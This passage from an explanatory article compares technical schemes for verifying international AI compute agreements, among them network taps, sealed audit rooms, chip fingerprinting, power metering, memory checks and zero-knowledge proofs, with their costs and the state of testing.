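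Each state would still need a source of chips for its own monitoring equipment. Cankaya treats any chip that a state did not make and assemble at home as untrusted. The United States and China both have trailing-node fabs, which should be adequate for the hashing, since the earlier estimates suggest that five SHA-3 circuits at 28 nm could keup up with a 100-gigabit cable. The signal processors that read the optical signals are harder to make. A smaller state might have to depend on an ally for its chips, which would give the ally a chance to deceive it.

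The Verifier also has to know the AI chips' true speed, as it does with a guarantee processor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing them with known chips or taking a few apart, which is a much smaller task than searching for a Trojan.

Above all, the Verifier has to know that all relevant chips are accounted for. If the fab in the earlier example kept back 30,000 dies a month, even perfect taps in every declared data centre would not detect them. A reader raised this objection in the online discussion of Cankaya's draft and argued that the scheme needs at least a chip-tracking system that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but considered it outside the proposal's scope, and expected the solutions to be more political than technical. That probably understates the technical work, because somebody still has to reconcile wafers, failed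 dies and memory purchases. Cankaya and colleagues also exclude undeclared computing from their design.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* describes a way to identify individual chips by their physical characteristics instead of by a stored key that somebody could extract. The method recognised up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. It could help confirm that a registered chip is still where it should be, but it cannot find unregistered chips.

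### The limits of watching from outside

The main argument for equipment inside the chip is that it has direct access to code and data, while outside equipment has to infer what the chip did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers outside equipment best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that a Verifier using power meters could reduce its uncertainty by repeating the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the power used. It cannot do the same for undeclared work, because it doesn't know what that work was. The Verifier's cluster would also differ from the monitored one in details such as cooling, and the paper states that no Verifier can repeat declared work in this way today.

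Taps give better evidence than power meters because repeating a calculation links a particular output to particular inputs. But a tap at the boundary records only what crosses it. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway is meant to stop undeclared results from leaving and does not directly prevent undeclared work. Their optional memory check would help. The Verifier fills the servers' memory with random data and demands randomly chosen pieces back within a short time, which shows that the memory holds nothing else. Checking the working memory of a group of servers this way would interrupt them for tens of minutes.

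Monitoring from inside the chip could in principle reveal more than monitoring from outside, but it is not ready either. Ansari judges that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 suits tasks on a single chip better than whole training runs. If the security features in existing chips turned out to be unfixable, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. For chips already in data centres, monitoring from outside is therefore probably the only realistic option for now, though it has a larger margin of error.

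### Comparison with joint production

| | Jointly built chip | Separately trusted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Estimated at two to four years on existing hardware, longer in new AI chips | Goal of weeks or months, once the equipment has been developed |
| Use with existing AI chips | Possible, with added hardware | Yes, by design |
| Intrusiveness | Observers and inspections at the fab and packaging plant, and a secure enclosure around the AI chip | Guards, sensors and a rival's computers in the data centre |
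| Remaining trust | The shared design, its manufacture and the enclosure | Each side's own chips, the optical parts, the physical barriers, and the absence of a flaw common to all the audit clusters |
| Count of all AI chips | Needed | Needed |

Cankaya sets the goal of weeks or months as a design requirement, and no trial yet supports it. Cankaya also wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, 1% would be $30 million.

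These schemes would move much of the intrusion from the fab to the data centre. That should suit chipmakers, but AI companies may like it less because a rival's computers would process their models and customer data, though only in a sealed room.

Testing is at an early stage. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues described in April 2026 is a software simulation that handles about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,600 times too slow for a 100-gigabit cable. They think a small team could build a hardware demonstration in a few months. Some of the parts are already used elsewhere. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. Cankaya has reproduced the exact rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model in software, and the engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experiments on wiping memory.

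A second proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, also avoids hardware that both sides must trust. The Verifier's device records commitments to encrypted traffic, and the Prover must later show that a permitted calculation would have predicted a randomly chosen output. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for other information. The calculation could take place in an enclosure that one side controls, but the paper only sketches a plan for a prototype.

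Both proposals could eventually replace the repeated calculation with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data. In one published test, a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on one A100 chip. At that rate, 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to limit violations to 0.028% of requests with 95% confidence. Leading models are much larger, and nobody has yet made these proofs reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding. As of December 2026, no known public test has combined the taps, the audit room and the physical barriers on a working AI cluster.
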